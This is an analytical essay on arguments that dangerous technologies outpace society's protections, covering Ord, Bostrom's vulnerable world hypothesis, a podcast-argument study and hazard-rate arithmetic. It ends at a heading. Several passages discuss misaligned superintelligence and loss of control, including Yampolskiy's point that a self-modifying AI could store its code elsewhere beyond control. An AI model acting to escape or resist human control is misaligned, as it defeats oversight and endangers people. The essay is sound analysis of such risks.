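# Arguments that a dangerous technology will outrun society's ability to manage it: how they work and how to judge them

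## The argument and where it comes from

The premises of an outpacing argument are that a technology is giving people the power to cause a disaster from which humanity could not recover, and that this power is growing faster than the knowledge, institutions and defences that would make it safe. The conclusion is that the disaster will probably come unless one of the two speeds changes. People have made such arguments, in varying terms, about nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and artificial intelligence.

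The claim that safety arrives late is unremarkable by itself. For decades people drove cars with little to hold them in their seats in a crash, while manufacturers and legislators slowly introduced seat belts, airbags and driving tests. Many people died, but the delay never threatened society as a whole, and those who remained learned something from each crash.

The existential version adds a claim about the size of the failure. If the first serious accident can kill everyone, or leave the survivors unable to rebuild, there will be no chance to add safeguards afterwards, as there was with seat belts in cars. Protection then has to come before the accident, and the delay that people could live with in the case of cars becomes the central problem.

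### The basic terms

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) includes, besides extinction, a worldwide collapse of civilisation with no recovery and a dystopia with no way out. He excludes even a new dark age, because humanity could eventually recover from it. A technology that could kill millions of people is therefore a very serious danger, but not necessarily an existential risk.

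A dangerous capability is an ability, provided by a technology, to do something that could cause the catastrophe in question. The ability to make a highly lethal virus that spreads easily may be one, but biotechnology as a whole is not. The ability need not belong to a person, because an AI system might act without a person directing each step.

Protection means everything that reduces the harm from a dangerous capability: defensive technology, safety research, law, institutions and habits. For cars, it includes seat belts, the laws that require them and the habit of wearing them. This broad definition matters because a critic who counts only legislation will nearly always find that protection is slow.

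The gap is the shortfall, at a given time, between the protection a dangerous capability calls for and the protection in place. Whether it grows or shrinks depends on how fast the need for protection rises and how fast society adds protection.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. It is one of several forms of protection, but much of the argument about AI depends on it. Ord says people need to learn how to align increasingly autonomous machines before those machines become more powerful than people.

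### From cultural lag to the wisdom race

The sociologist William F. Ogburn coined the term "cultural lag" in the 1922 book *Social Change*. He argued that in modern times material things such as machines and factories tend to change first, and the customs, laws and institutions for handling them change later, with a period of maladjustment in between. He tried to date this lag in the case of American forests, which people kept felling as if the supply were endless long after population and industry had grown. Ogburn judged that serious conservation should have begun around 1875 but began only after 1904, a lag of at least a quarter of a century.

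Ogburn's lags do harm for a while and then usually close, and none of them ends in extinction. Ogburn acknowledged a difficulty that every later version of the argument shares. Dating a lag means deciding when the adjustment ought to have come, and an existing arrangement looks late as soon as people can imagine a better one. The sociologist C. Wright Mills later complained that talk of cultural lag disguises value judgements as statements about timing. Anyone who says that protection is behind should be ready to state the standard they are using.

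In *Can we survive technology?*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1955), then a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, gave a reason why lags that people used to survive might become much more dangerous. He argued that through most of the industrial revolution, faster technology had meant larger operations over a wider territory, and this expansion absorbed the strains. By 1955, the expansion was reaching the limits set by the size of the earth. Weapons were the clearest example of the problem, because even a minor advance in nuclear arms could decide a war before anyone could devise a countermeasure.

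Von Neumann thought that banning the dangerous technologies would not work. Useful and harmful techniques lie too close together, and an authority strong enough to enforce a worldwide ban could exist only after countries had settled the conflicts that made it necessary. The remaining option was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". His most hopeful answer to whether people could adjust quickly enough was that the human species had come through similar tests before. This answer is odd, because he had just explained why the conditions behind that record no longer held.

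The astronomer Carl Sagan recast the contrast as one between power and wisdom. Sagan had been on the team that worked out how smoke from a nuclear war might darken and chill the earth. In a passage of *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) that Ord quotes, Sagan wrote that many modern dangers arise from science and technology, but more fundamentally because "we have become powerful without becoming ...". Sagan expected humanity to destroy itself if it kept gaining power without gaining wisdom. This version is more memorable than Ogburn's but much vaguer, because wisdom can't be dated the way a conservation law can.

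In a 2020 talk, *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves*, Ord credits Sagan with the point. Ord's book *The Precipice*, published the same year, develops it into a general case. It argues that humanity's power crossed a threshold in 1945 with the first atomic bomb, while its wisdom, by which Ord means something like maturity, coordination and foresight, has grown "only falteringly, if at all". The risk rises as this gap widens, and humanity cannot reduce it by trial and error, because an existential catastrophe allows no second chance. Ord's best guess is that humanity faced about a one in a hundred chance of extinction or unrecoverable collapse in the twentieth century, and that it faces about a one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the twenty-first. If power keeps outgrowing wisdom, Ord expects the risk to be higher still in the next century.

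Ord presents these numbers as imprecise and open to revision, since there are no past cases from which to calculate the chance of an unprecedented event. Ord does not consider extinction inevitable or even the most likely outcome. The argument predicts catastrophe if the gap keeps growing, but Ord thinks humanity will probably get through because people will respond. Ord also quotes Barack Obama, then US president, making much the same argument about institutions instead of wisdom, and institutions are at least something an observer could examine. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects that nobody has ever made the appeal to wisdom precise.

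The physicist Max Tegmark (2016), in *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up*, describes a race between the power of technology and people's wisdom in managing it. Power accelerates because each breakthrough helps people make the next one. People have traditionally gained wisdom from mistakes, inventing fire extinguishers after they had fire and seat belts after they had cars. Tegmark argues that learning from mistakes is no longer enough for nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and future strong AI, because the first attempt may be the only one. He also argues that wisdom lags because people who each follow their own incentives can all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

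The argument depends mostly on the claim that learning from mistakes fails for dangerous technologies, and that claim is less secure than it looks. Tegmark counts more than a dozen occasions on which the world came close to accidental nuclear war. Near misses like these are also mistakes, and people can survive them and learn from them. Whether learning from mistakes fails for a given technology depends on whether smaller failures come before the fatal one and whether anybody acts on them.

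### How common the argument is in the debate about AI

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) gives some idea of how often people argue this way about AI today. The study covers all but two episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast from episode 1 (April 2018) to episode 493 (March 2026). The interviews typically last two to three hours, and the guests include AI safety researchers, leading technologists and entrepreneurs.

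Two language models separately summarised what each guest had said about the risks and effects of AI, picked out the guest's conclusions, and listed the premises behind each one, including unstated ones. A third model compared the two versions at each step and produced the final text. The models also labelled every premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement. Koçak and colleagues call a conclusion and the linked premises that support it a reasoning chain.

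The procedure yielded 1,943 conclusions about AI risk. Of these, 209 concern existential risk: 106 pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. Koçak and colleagues then had the models group the chains on each side by the causal mechanism they rely on. On the pessimistic side, 11 chains rest on technology outpacing human oversight. Fourteen chains, from 12 speakers, rest on a misaligned superintelligence, meaning an AI system that is far more capable than people and pursues goals that take no account of them.

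Roughly a tenth of the pessimistic case on the podcast is explicitly an outpacing argument. The true share is probably higher, because someone who fears a misaligned superintelligence usually assumes that alignment research will not have succeeded by the time such a system exists. That is an outpacing premise even when the speaker emphasizes something else.

Koçak and colleagues also compared over 9,000 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic chains, using the models to find where each pair clashed. In 82 per cent of the pairs, the two conclusions were inconsistent with each other. The models then separated root disagreements from those that follow from another disagreement. In an average clashing pair, about 40 per cent of the root disagreements concerned causes, about 26 per cent forecasts, 19 per cent current facts and 11 per cent value judgements. Current facts made up a much larger share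 of the premises, nearly 39 per cent.

So the two sides disagree mainly about forecasts and causes. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy disagree about whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace. This makes the argument somewhat easier to judge, because evidence can bear on a forecast or a causal claim in a way that it seldom can on a conflict of values.

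A single podcast can show which arguments prominent people make about AI, and long interviews with one host make their reasoning easier to compare than short press quotations would. But the ratio of 106 to 87 does not measure how common each view is among AI researchers, let alone the public, because Fridman's guests are not a random sample of either group, the conversations lean towards science and technology, and a guest who returns for another episode counts again.

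The extraction of the chains looks sound. Two doctoral students checked 200 of them and accepted 196 without reservation, although they could see the models' answers while judging. Koçak and colleagues do not assess whether any of the premises is true, and an argument's popularity on a podcast is not evidence that its premises are true or false.

### What a judge of the argument has to ask

The history leaves several questions open. The order in which someone judging the argument answers them matters, because nobody can measure how fast something is changing before identifying what it is.

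1. What exactly are the premises, including the ones the speaker has left out?
2. Does the gap lead to catastrophe? Society lived with Ogburn's lags for decades, so the step from "behind" to "doomed" needs an argument of its own.
3. How fast are the dangerous capability and the protection each advancing, and in what units? Software security is a good place to practise, because attackers and defenders both leave records.
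4. Does protection speed up as the danger grows or as people notice it?
5. What became of earlier predictions of the same form?
6. How much evidence should a judge demand, when waiting for certainty could mean waiting until it is too late?

The answers may well differ from one technology to another. Ord considers biotechnology and AI the most concerning emerging technologies, and protections against a virus have little in common with protections against a misaligned AI system. Anyone judging the argument has to ask the questions separately about engineered pathogens and advanced AI before asking how much an argument of this form can establish.

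## Writing the argument out as premises

People seldom state an outpacing argument in full. A speaker says that AI or biotechnology is advancing faster than society can manage it, and the audience has to work out how that leads to extinction. Anyone who wants to judge the argument should write out the missing steps. If all six of the following premises are true, an existential catastrophe will happen:

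1. The technology will reach a level at which it could cause an existential catastrophe.
2. Adequate protection will not be in place by then.
3. Protection will not speed up enough once the danger shows.
4. During the gap, someone or something will use the capability or set it off.
5. The harm will be existential in scale, and not merely large.
6. Humanity will not recover or get a second attempt.

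An argument of this form cannot make its conclusion more likely than its least likely premise, so strong support for five premises does not make up for a sixth that is a guess.

Premises 5 and 6 overlap, because a loss counts as existential only if it is permanent. It helps to separate them because they rest on different evidence, so premise 5 covers only how far the harm reaches and premise 6 covers whether it lasts. How many people a virus would reach is a question for epidemiologists, while the chance that survivors would rebuild depends on how many remain, what they know and what they can grow.

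### How each premise could fail

The argument needs all six premises, because if any one were false and the other five true, the catastrophe might not follow.

Premise 1 would be false in a world where no possible invention could do worse than blow up a building, even if new weapons kept coming, protection was always late and some people would gladly kill everyone. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) calls a roughly similar belief the Friendly World Hypothesis: people are extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if government stays as weak as it is now. He once thought that whether easy, ruinous inventions were possible depended only on physics and the existing level of technology. He now thinks that other facts matter too. For instance, whether a molecule can start a pandemic depends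 on the immune systems it encounters.

A feeling that premise 1 is absurd is weak evidence against it. Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff of the US armed forces at the end of the Second World War, predicted "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames, so the inhabitants would hardly know what fire was. But magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen out of carbon dioxide. Once somebody learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark, they could set the sands alight, and the fire would consume everything in its path. The example illustrates that a world can be in great danger without its inhabitants having any reason to suspect it, though it is no evidence that anything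 similar is possible on Earth.

Premise 2 fails if protection starts far enough ahead, because it can then advance more slowly than the dangerous technology and still arrive in time. Suppose every building had air filters that stop any virus ten years before anyone could design a lethal one. Virology could then advance much faster than filtration, and the filters would still be there when people needed them. Differential technological development aims for this outcome by speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, so that protection arrives first.

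If premise 3 is false, protection comes late, but people react. For example, a designed virus might escape from a laboratory and kill ten thousand people. Governments would then put in place within months the protections they had put off for years, and they would finish before anyone made a worse virus.

Premise 4 fails if the capability exists and nothing prevents its use, but nobody uses it. Nuclear weapons are the closest real case. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that nobody has exploded an atomic bomb in war since 1945, and that only nine states have such weapons. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) makes a similar point about dangerous technologies that AI might help people invent, arguing that developing one does not make its use highly likely.

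Unlike premise 1, which is about what could happen, premise 5 is about what will happen. A virus might be able to infect everyone but still miss a few islands that closed their ports in time. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris, 2021) discusses nuclear war, which could kill more people than any event in history but which experts think is relatively unlikely to cause extinction. The explosions would not reach everyone, so extinction would have to come indirectly and over years, as land became uninhabitable and essential resources ran out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) analyses literal extinction separately from the collapse of civilisation, and anyone who makes an outpacing argument should do the same.

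Finally, premise 6 fails if civilisation collapses everywhere but the survivors rebuild it over several centuries and manage the technology better the second time. Rebuilding alone would not be enough. Bostrom describes a world so damaged by bombs that nobody can make another, and notes that people who recovered would still remember the dangerous knowledge or would rediscover it.

Irreversibility can also support premise 3, as in Tegmark's argument about learning from mistakes, but only if no smaller failures come first or people ignore the ones that do.

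### Deadlines, trends and the speed of events

The argument comes in at least four versions, which rely on different premises.

In the deadline version, two research programmes run at once, and humanity is lost if the dangerous one finishes before the protective one. For AI, the two programmes are making systems more capable and learning to align them. This version relies mainly on premise 2 and needs no claim about which programme is advancing faster. Alignment research could be advancing faster than capability research and still finish later, because it has more left to do.

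Nobody knows how much work is left in either programme, and experts have been badly wrong about this kind of thing before. In September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Bostrom recounts how Leo Szilard read a report of the speech, went for a walk in annoyance and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Supporters of the deadline version can answer that finishing alignment too early does no harm, while finishing it too late might be fatal, so not knowing the order is itself a reason to be careful. This seems right, but a reason to be careful is much weaker than a reason to expect catastrophe. It is also not always clear which programme a piece of work belongs to, because the same people, and sometimes the same experiments, advance both.

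Sagan and Ord put forward the diverging-trends version, in which power grows and wisdom does not keep up. It relies on premises 2 and 3, since the gap has to keep widening even as people notice it. It is probably the easiest of the four versions to believe, but it also leaves the most out. Since a widening gap is not itself an event, the speaker still has to name a capability, say who would use it and explain why the harm would reach everyone.

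A third version is about the speed of events. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* (2024) includes it under the name "loss of control via speed". The argument is that advancing AI may produce very rapid changes, and that faster change leaves groups of people less able to review what is going on, respond to problems, negotiate and alter course. Events could move so fast that human efforts at safety have almost no effect, and those efforts may be what prevents extremely bad outcomes. The speed could be how fast AI systems act, how fast developers release new systems, how fast AI invents other technologies such as weapons, or how fast society changes as a result.

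In this version of the argument, people lack time rather than knowledge. They might have excellent safety measures and no chance to apply them. The argument therefore relies heavily on premise 3 and gives almost no support for premises 4, 5 and 6. Grace and Young also object that the pace at which people can take part in decisions is not fixed, because AI will probably speed that up too.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

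The fourth version is that if enough people have access to a sufficiently destructive capability, one of them will use it. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is a general form of this argument.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can draw balls but cannot put them back. The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point yield capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This condition has three features:

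- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law.
- Countries have no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

To show how these features could combine, Bostrom asks what would have happened if Szilard had found an easy way to make a nuclear explosion, such as sending an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. Secrecy would fail, because other physicists would sooner or later make the same discovery. No government could get rid of all the glass, metal and batteries. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city given the chance and could not be deterred, which would mean more than 8,000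 people in a population of eight billion.

Ease of use and destructiveness can make up for each other. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities might escape destruction. If the same five people could spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom expects civilisation would probably end within a few years.

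Much of Bostrom's paper can be read as a study of premise 4, because it covers several other ways people might set off a catastrophe. Two nuclear powers might each gain by striking first. Millions of people might each do slight damage for a small private benefit, as they do with greenhouse gases, until the total was ruinous. Or people who all meant well might make a mistake. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and calculations correctly showed that it would not. But scientists miscalculated the yield of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, which produced 15 megatons instead of the expected 6.

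The hypothesis offers much less support for premises 5 and 6. Bostrom counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He chose this threshold because he wants to know what would justify much stronger policing and global governance, and a disaster well short of extinction might be enough. So the hypothesis could be true even if an existential catastrophe never happens. Bostrom mentions a stricter, existential version but does not use it. He also leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

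The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects to Bostrom's treatment of invention as a series of more or less random draws. He argues that researchers could map which technologies depend on which others, identify the dangerous ones in advance and avoid them, so that development need never reach a black ball. He puts the burden of proof on those who consider such a map impossible. This seems too generous to the proposal, because a civilisation that relied on the map would need to know that the map was complete. Malicious people could also use it to find dangerous technologies. Nielsen observes that merely naming a dangerous invention can hasten its arrival, and thinks that early warnings about AI inspired several founders of today's leading AI companies.

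Ćirković also proposes shrinking the apocalyptic residual. He argues that totalitarian governments and ideologies radicalise many of the people in it. Shrinking it may be a good idea for other reasons, but Bostrom gives grounds for thinking that it would not help much. Nobody knows whether a black ball would require one willing person or many thousands, so Bostrom treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving the residual reduces it by only 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If the uncertainty spans three to six orders of magnitude, that cuts the risk by roughly 5 to 10 per cent, which matches Bostrom's own estimate.

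Supporters of rapid and open technological progress accept that there may be black balls, but suggest that each has at least one antidote among the white ones, as a cheap vaccine might be for an engineered virus. In that case, people should draw more balls at once. If an urn of ten balls contains one black ball and one antidote, drawing one ball at a time gives an even chance that the antidote comes first. Drawing five at a time raises the chance that it comes first or in the same handful to 13 in 18, or about 72 per cent. Drawing faster also helps, because it shortens the wait for an antidote that comes after the black ball.

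The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that discovering an antidote is the same as being protected by it. A dangerous technology may do its damage with one use in one place, whereas a vaccine has to reach billions of people. Faster research does not necessarily speed up factories, regulators and clinics. The reply also assumes that an antidote exists. Bostrom thinks there may be none for nuclear weapons, in which case the world would stay vulnerable however quickly people worked.

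The same critics argue more convincingly against Bostrom's remedy. A world government strong enough to watch everyone could carry out massacres or stop progress altogether, and it would have a strong incentive to build dangerous weapons itself to stay in power. Bostrom acknowledges that his remedies have serious potential downsides but says almost nothing about them. This objection applies only to the remedy, because the world could be vulnerable even if every known remedy were worse than the danger.

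### A worked example: LeCun and Yampolskiy

Koçak and colleagues extracted arguments from podcasts, and those of Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy make one of the clearest comparisons. The two men appeared in separate episodes, so they were not answering each other.

LeCun concludes that people are overstating the catastrophic risks from AI and can manage them through gradual development and countermeasures. He expects superintelligence to emerge step by step, with developers first building systems as smart as a cat and adding guardrails as they work upwards. He compares this to turbojets, which engineers refined over decades without starting from a general theory of safety, and which became safer as they improved. He argues that AI systems will have no built-in wish to dominate, since their makers have reasons to make them submissive. Many groups will be building AI at the same time, so if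 some systems go rogue, people can use the good ones against them. If someone uses AI to manipulate a person, that person's own AI assistant will block the attempt, much as a spam filter would. LeCun also says that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough in history.

Yampolskiy concludes that controlling superintelligence is effectively unsolvable in the long run, and compares permanent control to a perpetual motion machine. Permanent control would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a hundred years or more. AI systems will keep improving, will eventually modify themselves and will deal with malevolent people. Mathematical verification can approach certainty but never reach it, and a system that rewrites itself can store parts of its code elsewhere. People can recover from other computer security failures, but not from an existential catastrophe.

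Koçak and colleagues found seven disagreements between these arguments, of which three are roots and the other four follow from one of the three.

Four of the disagreements between LeCun and Yampolskiy depend on a forecast of whether AI capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace. They are the disagreements over guardrails, obedience, whether better AI is safer AI, and whether to compare AI to turbojets or perpetual motion. This forecast affects premises 2 and 3. If LeCun's forecast is right, developers will have time to build guardrails for each level of capability before the next one arrives. But their views do not quite contradict each other. AI could advance gradually, as LeCun expects, and still end up modifying itself beyond anyone's control, as Yampolskiy expects. To settle the matter, they would have to say how long developers take to build working safeguards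 for each new level, and how long that level lasts.

The second source of disagreement is causal and concerns premises 5 and 6. LeCun thinks that a large number of good AI systems could contain a rogue one, which would keep a failure from spreading to everyone. Yampolskiy answers that existential failures cannot be undone. That does not fully answer LeCun, who claims that the good systems would step in before the failure became existential. They need to discuss whether the defending systems would be strong enough and would stay on people's side.

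The remaining source of disagreement is factual. It is whether the historical pattern of countermeasures applies to risks that allow no second chance. Premise 3 depends on the answer, and premise 6 is the reason for doubt. Yampolskiy has the stronger argument here. People can only have a record of disasters that somebody survived, so the record would look the same whether or not disasters that kill everyone were possible. We can still use it to learn how quickly people respond to smaller failures, which is useful if those come first.

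Writing out the premises also shows that Yampolskiy's and LeCun's conclusions can both be true. Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent safety, while LeCun concludes that people can manage the risk. Airlines manage the risk of crashes well, even though nobody can guarantee that an airliner will never crash. To get from "no guarantee" to "catastrophe is likely", Yampolskiy needs a further premise, that even a small chance of fatal failure becomes a large one if it is repeated for long enough. Whether it does depends on how the yearly risk changes over time.

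### Putting another technology into the argument

An argument proves too much if the same reasoning would also prove something false. A reader can test for this by replacing the technology with one that everybody knows is safe enough and checking whether the argument still seems to hold.

Cars are a good substitute for AI in the argument because their safeguards came decades late. If a speaker claims only that protection is late, that it is not catching up and that somebody is bound to misuse the technology, the argument works equally well for cars. Premises 1 and 5 are false for cars, so those are the ones the speaker has neglected.

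AI Impacts objects that its own summary of the speed argument seems to support concern about a wide range of technologies and may not help predict which ones deserve it. Grace and Young raise the same objection to other arguments on their list. If AI is dangerous because it will have very large effects, then electricity production should be an existential risk too. The argument that AI is dangerous because it gives people more power to pursue conflicting ideals also applies to anything else that empowers people.

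The substitute has to be something that really is safe, because if it is dangerous as well, the argument has passed the test. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives corporations as a reason to doubt the usual argument about AI, since they also have great abilities and pursue goals of their own, and they have not destroyed humanity. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace, points out that governments are the most powerful human organisations, so we should expect the largest risks from them. This reply has some force, since governments built the 70,000 nuclear warheads that existed at the peak of the Cold War.

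If a critic substitutes a safe technology into the argument, a defender must say how the dangerous one differs and which premise that difference supports. For an engineered virus, the difference could be that it copies itself, so one release can reach people on every continent. A car crash cannot spread this way, so the difference supports premise 5. Calling a technology "unprecedented" or "more powerful" is not enough, because people could have said the same of electricity.

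The answer is less straightforward for AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists AI's role as a participant in technological development among the features that distinguish it from conventional technology. Cars, for example, did not help to design faster cars. If AI systems speed up the development of dangerous capabilities, people have less time to respond, and premise 3 becomes more likely. But the same systems could also speed up the development of protections, so the defender has to explain why they would speed up the dangers more.

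Reassuring arguments deserve the same treatment. The premise that improving a technology makes it safer may hold for turbojets, but it doesn't seem to hold for nuclear missiles. Another premise is that a countermeasure always follows a breakthrough, but no countermeasure can stop a large nuclear attack. LeCun, too, needs to explain why AI is more like a jet engine than a missile.

### Common faults

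A common mistake is to say that one thing is growing "faster" than another without using a common unit. If a speaker plots AI test scores and the number of AI safety laws on the same graph, the two lines have different scales, so the speaker can make them cross anywhere by stretching one of the axes. Comparing growth rates, such as doubling every year and doubling every three years, avoids this problem but doesn't give the size of the gap. For that, the speaker has to estimate how much protection each increase in capability requires.

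Another fault is leaving out a premise. Koçak and colleagues found that 76 per cent of the conclusions about AI in their study rested on at least one unstated premise. Speakers nearly always stated their facts and forecasts, but they left out about a third of their causal claims. Someone listening to an outpacing argument will therefore usually hear how fast the technology is moving, but may not hear why anyone would set off a catastrophe or how it would reach everybody. Even Yampolskiy, whose argument is unusually explicit, leaves out the premise that no complex software has ever stayed free of bugs indefinitely.

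A third fault is to slide from "might lag" to "will lag". In AI Impacts' list, the speed argument begins with the premise that advancing AI "may tend to produce" very rapid changes. Two months later, Grace and Young summarized the argument with "will produce" instead. Neither text gives evidence for the stronger wording. Both summarize what other people argue, so the change may only be an attempt at brevity, but it turns a possibility into a prediction. Grace and Young then write that events "could" become too fast for people to make meaningful choices, and conclude that the future is "likely" to be bad if people are not involved in choosing it. A reader can easily forget that this conclusion rests on a "could".

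Vold and Harris avoid this slide in their reconstruction of the case about AI. They start from the premises that it is possible to build an AI system with a decisive advantage over every other form of intelligence, that people may be unable to control it, and that it could have any kind of goal. They add that AI systems are likely to adopt intermediate goals that conflict with human interests. They conclude that it is possible to build AI systems that pose an existential threat, which is about as much as the premises support. The stronger conclusion that such a system will cause a catastrophe also requires the premises that somebody will build one and that nobody will have learned to control it by then.

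## Calculating whether a gap leads to catastrophe

Simple arithmetic can check Yampolskiy's missing premise, that a small chance of fatal failure becomes a large one over time. Contrary to what most people would expect from talk of "outpacing", catastrophe can be certain even when protection improves faster than danger grows. Danger can also stay ahead of protection for decades while the total risk remains only a few per cent.

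### Adding up the yearly risk

The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Cumulative risk is the hazard rate added up over time. The probability of survival is e^(−X), where X is the cumulative risk and e is about 2.718.

If the hazard rate stays at 1 per cent a year, the cumulative risk over a century is 100 × 0.01 = 1, so the chance of surviving is e^(−1), or about 37 per cent. Multiplying 0.99 by itself a hundred times gives almost the same answer.

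Cumulative risk is the hazard rate added up over time. It can be greater than 1, so it is not a probability, but when it is small it is close to the probability of catastrophe. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) gives the example of a hazard rate of 0.01 a month, which adds up to 0.12 over a year and means an 11 per cent chance of catastrophe. The difference grows as cumulative risk rises, and a cumulative risk of 3 means a 95 per cent chance of catastrophe.

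Any steady hazard rate, however low, is therefore fatal in the long run. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of surviving two centuries is about 14 per cent, and of surviving five, less than 1 per cent. If humanity faced Ord's one in six risk every century, not just this one, its chance of lasting a thousand years would be about 16 per cent.

To prevent catastrophe in the long run, protection has to keep gaining on the danger, not just keep up with it. Suppose a technology becomes twice as dangerous every ten years, and over the same ten years people learn to stop half of what used to get through. The hazard rate then stays the same, and if it is 1 per cent a year, catastrophe is nearly certain within a few centuries.

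The most useful model of this problem is in *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024). It shows that humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely only if cumulative risk is finite, which roughly means that the hazard rate must fall towards zero. Anyone who thinks the risk is high today and still hopes for a long future must therefore accept the "time of perils" hypothesis, that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree with Thorstad that people have mostly asserted this hypothesis without defending it.

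Trammell and Aschenbrenner count only catastrophes that people cause, so "indefinitely" ignores natural disasters such as asteroid impacts, which would end humanity sooner or later. Leaving these out makes little difference over any period that matters here, because the natural risk of extinction is below one in 870,000 a year, according to the estimate they cite.

These calculations also treat the hazard rate as known, which it never is. The right method is to calculate the chance of survival for each possible rate and then average the results. Suppose someone thinks the rate is equally likely to be zero or 2 per cent a year. Survival over a century is certain in the first case and has a chance of about 14 per cent in the second, so the overall chance is about 57 per cent. Averaging the rates first gives 1 per cent a year and a survival chance of only 37 per cent, which makes catastrophe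 look more likely than the person's own beliefs imply.

### Falling risk and certain catastrophe

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which danger and protection both grow, each at its own rate. With a constant added to set the scale, it is:

hazard rate = c × danger × exposure

Danger grows as (1+t)^k, where t is the number of years from now and k sets how fast it grows. Exposure is the share of the danger that protection fails to stop, and it shrinks as (1+t)^(−2). After nine years, for example, exposure is a hundredth of what it was at the start. Multiplying the two gives a hazard rate of c(1+t)^(k−2), where c is the hazard rate at the start.

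Adding this up over all future years gives a cumulative risk of c/(1−k) if k is below 1, and an infinite one if k is 1 or more. Trammell and Aschenbrenner in effect set c at 1, but 0.05 is easier to picture, because the hazard rate then starts at 5 per cent a year.

| k | Hazard rate after 100 years | Chance of surviving 100 years | Cumulative risk over all time | Chance of surviving indefinitely |
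|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0005% a year | 95% | 0.05 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.005% a year | 91% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.9 | 0.03% a year | 83% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 1.5 | 0.5% a year | 40% | infinite | 0% |

When k is 1.5, danger grows more slowly than protection improves. The yearly risk falls from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent in a century and to 0.05 per cent in ten thousand years, and it keeps falling. Catastrophe is still certain eventually, even though anyone looking at a graph of the yearly risk would think that society was winning, because the risk falls so slowly that the sum of the yearly risks grows without limit. The chance of surviving a thousand years is about 5 per cent.

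The dividing line is at k = 1, even though danger and protection are evenly matched at k = 2. When k is 1, the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/(1+t). The risk between years 100 and 1,000 is then about the same as the risk between years 1,000 and 10,000, because the second period has about a tenth of the yearly risk and ten times as many years. Each further tenfold stretch adds about the same amount again, so the total grows without limit. When k is greater than 1, each stretch adds less than the one before, and the total approaches a limit.

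In the line for k = 0.9, survival is possible, but much of the risk is far in the future. Only about half of the cumulative risk comes in the first thousand years. A forecaster who stopped at the end of the century would put the chance of survival at 83 per cent instead of 61 per cent.

A catastrophe that is certain over unlimited time may still be unlikely in any period that living people can plan for, and a person may reasonably care much more about the next two centuries than about the year 10,000. Anyone making an outpacing argument should therefore state the period they mean. Over the near term, the risk depends on the current hazard rate, but over the long term it depends on how steeply that rate falls.

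### A gap that closes

In the opposite case, danger outpaces protection for 20 years, and the annual hazard rate climbs steadily from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent. A new defence then removes the danger completely.

The average rate over the period is 0.3 per cent a year, so the cumulative risk is 20 × 0.003 = 0.06, which gives about a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe. Humanity probably survived, even though danger outpaced protection for all 20 years. A 6 per cent chance of losing everything is terrible and would justify a great deal of effort to reduce it, but it does not mean that catastrophe is likely.

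Changing the assumptions alters the total a lot. If every yearly figure were ten times as high, the chance of catastrophe would be about 45 per cent. If the gap lasted 60 years with the same average rate, it would be about 16 per cent. If the defence only brought the rate back to its starting level of 0.1 per cent, the following thousand years would add 1 to the cumulative risk and leave a 35 per cent chance of survival. Nearly all the risk in this last case comes from that long period, when nothing seems to be getting worse, rather than from the 20 years when danger was visibly running ahead.

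Whether a gap between danger and protection leads to catastrophe depends on how large it gets, how long it lasts and what ends it. Danger outpacing protection is neither necessary nor sufficient. The hazard rate depends on the size of the gap, but also on whether anyone would use the capability and whether the harm would be existential. Two equally under-protected technologies could differ a thousandfold in risk if one requires a large laboratory and the other only a kitchen.

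### Why moving faster can lower the total

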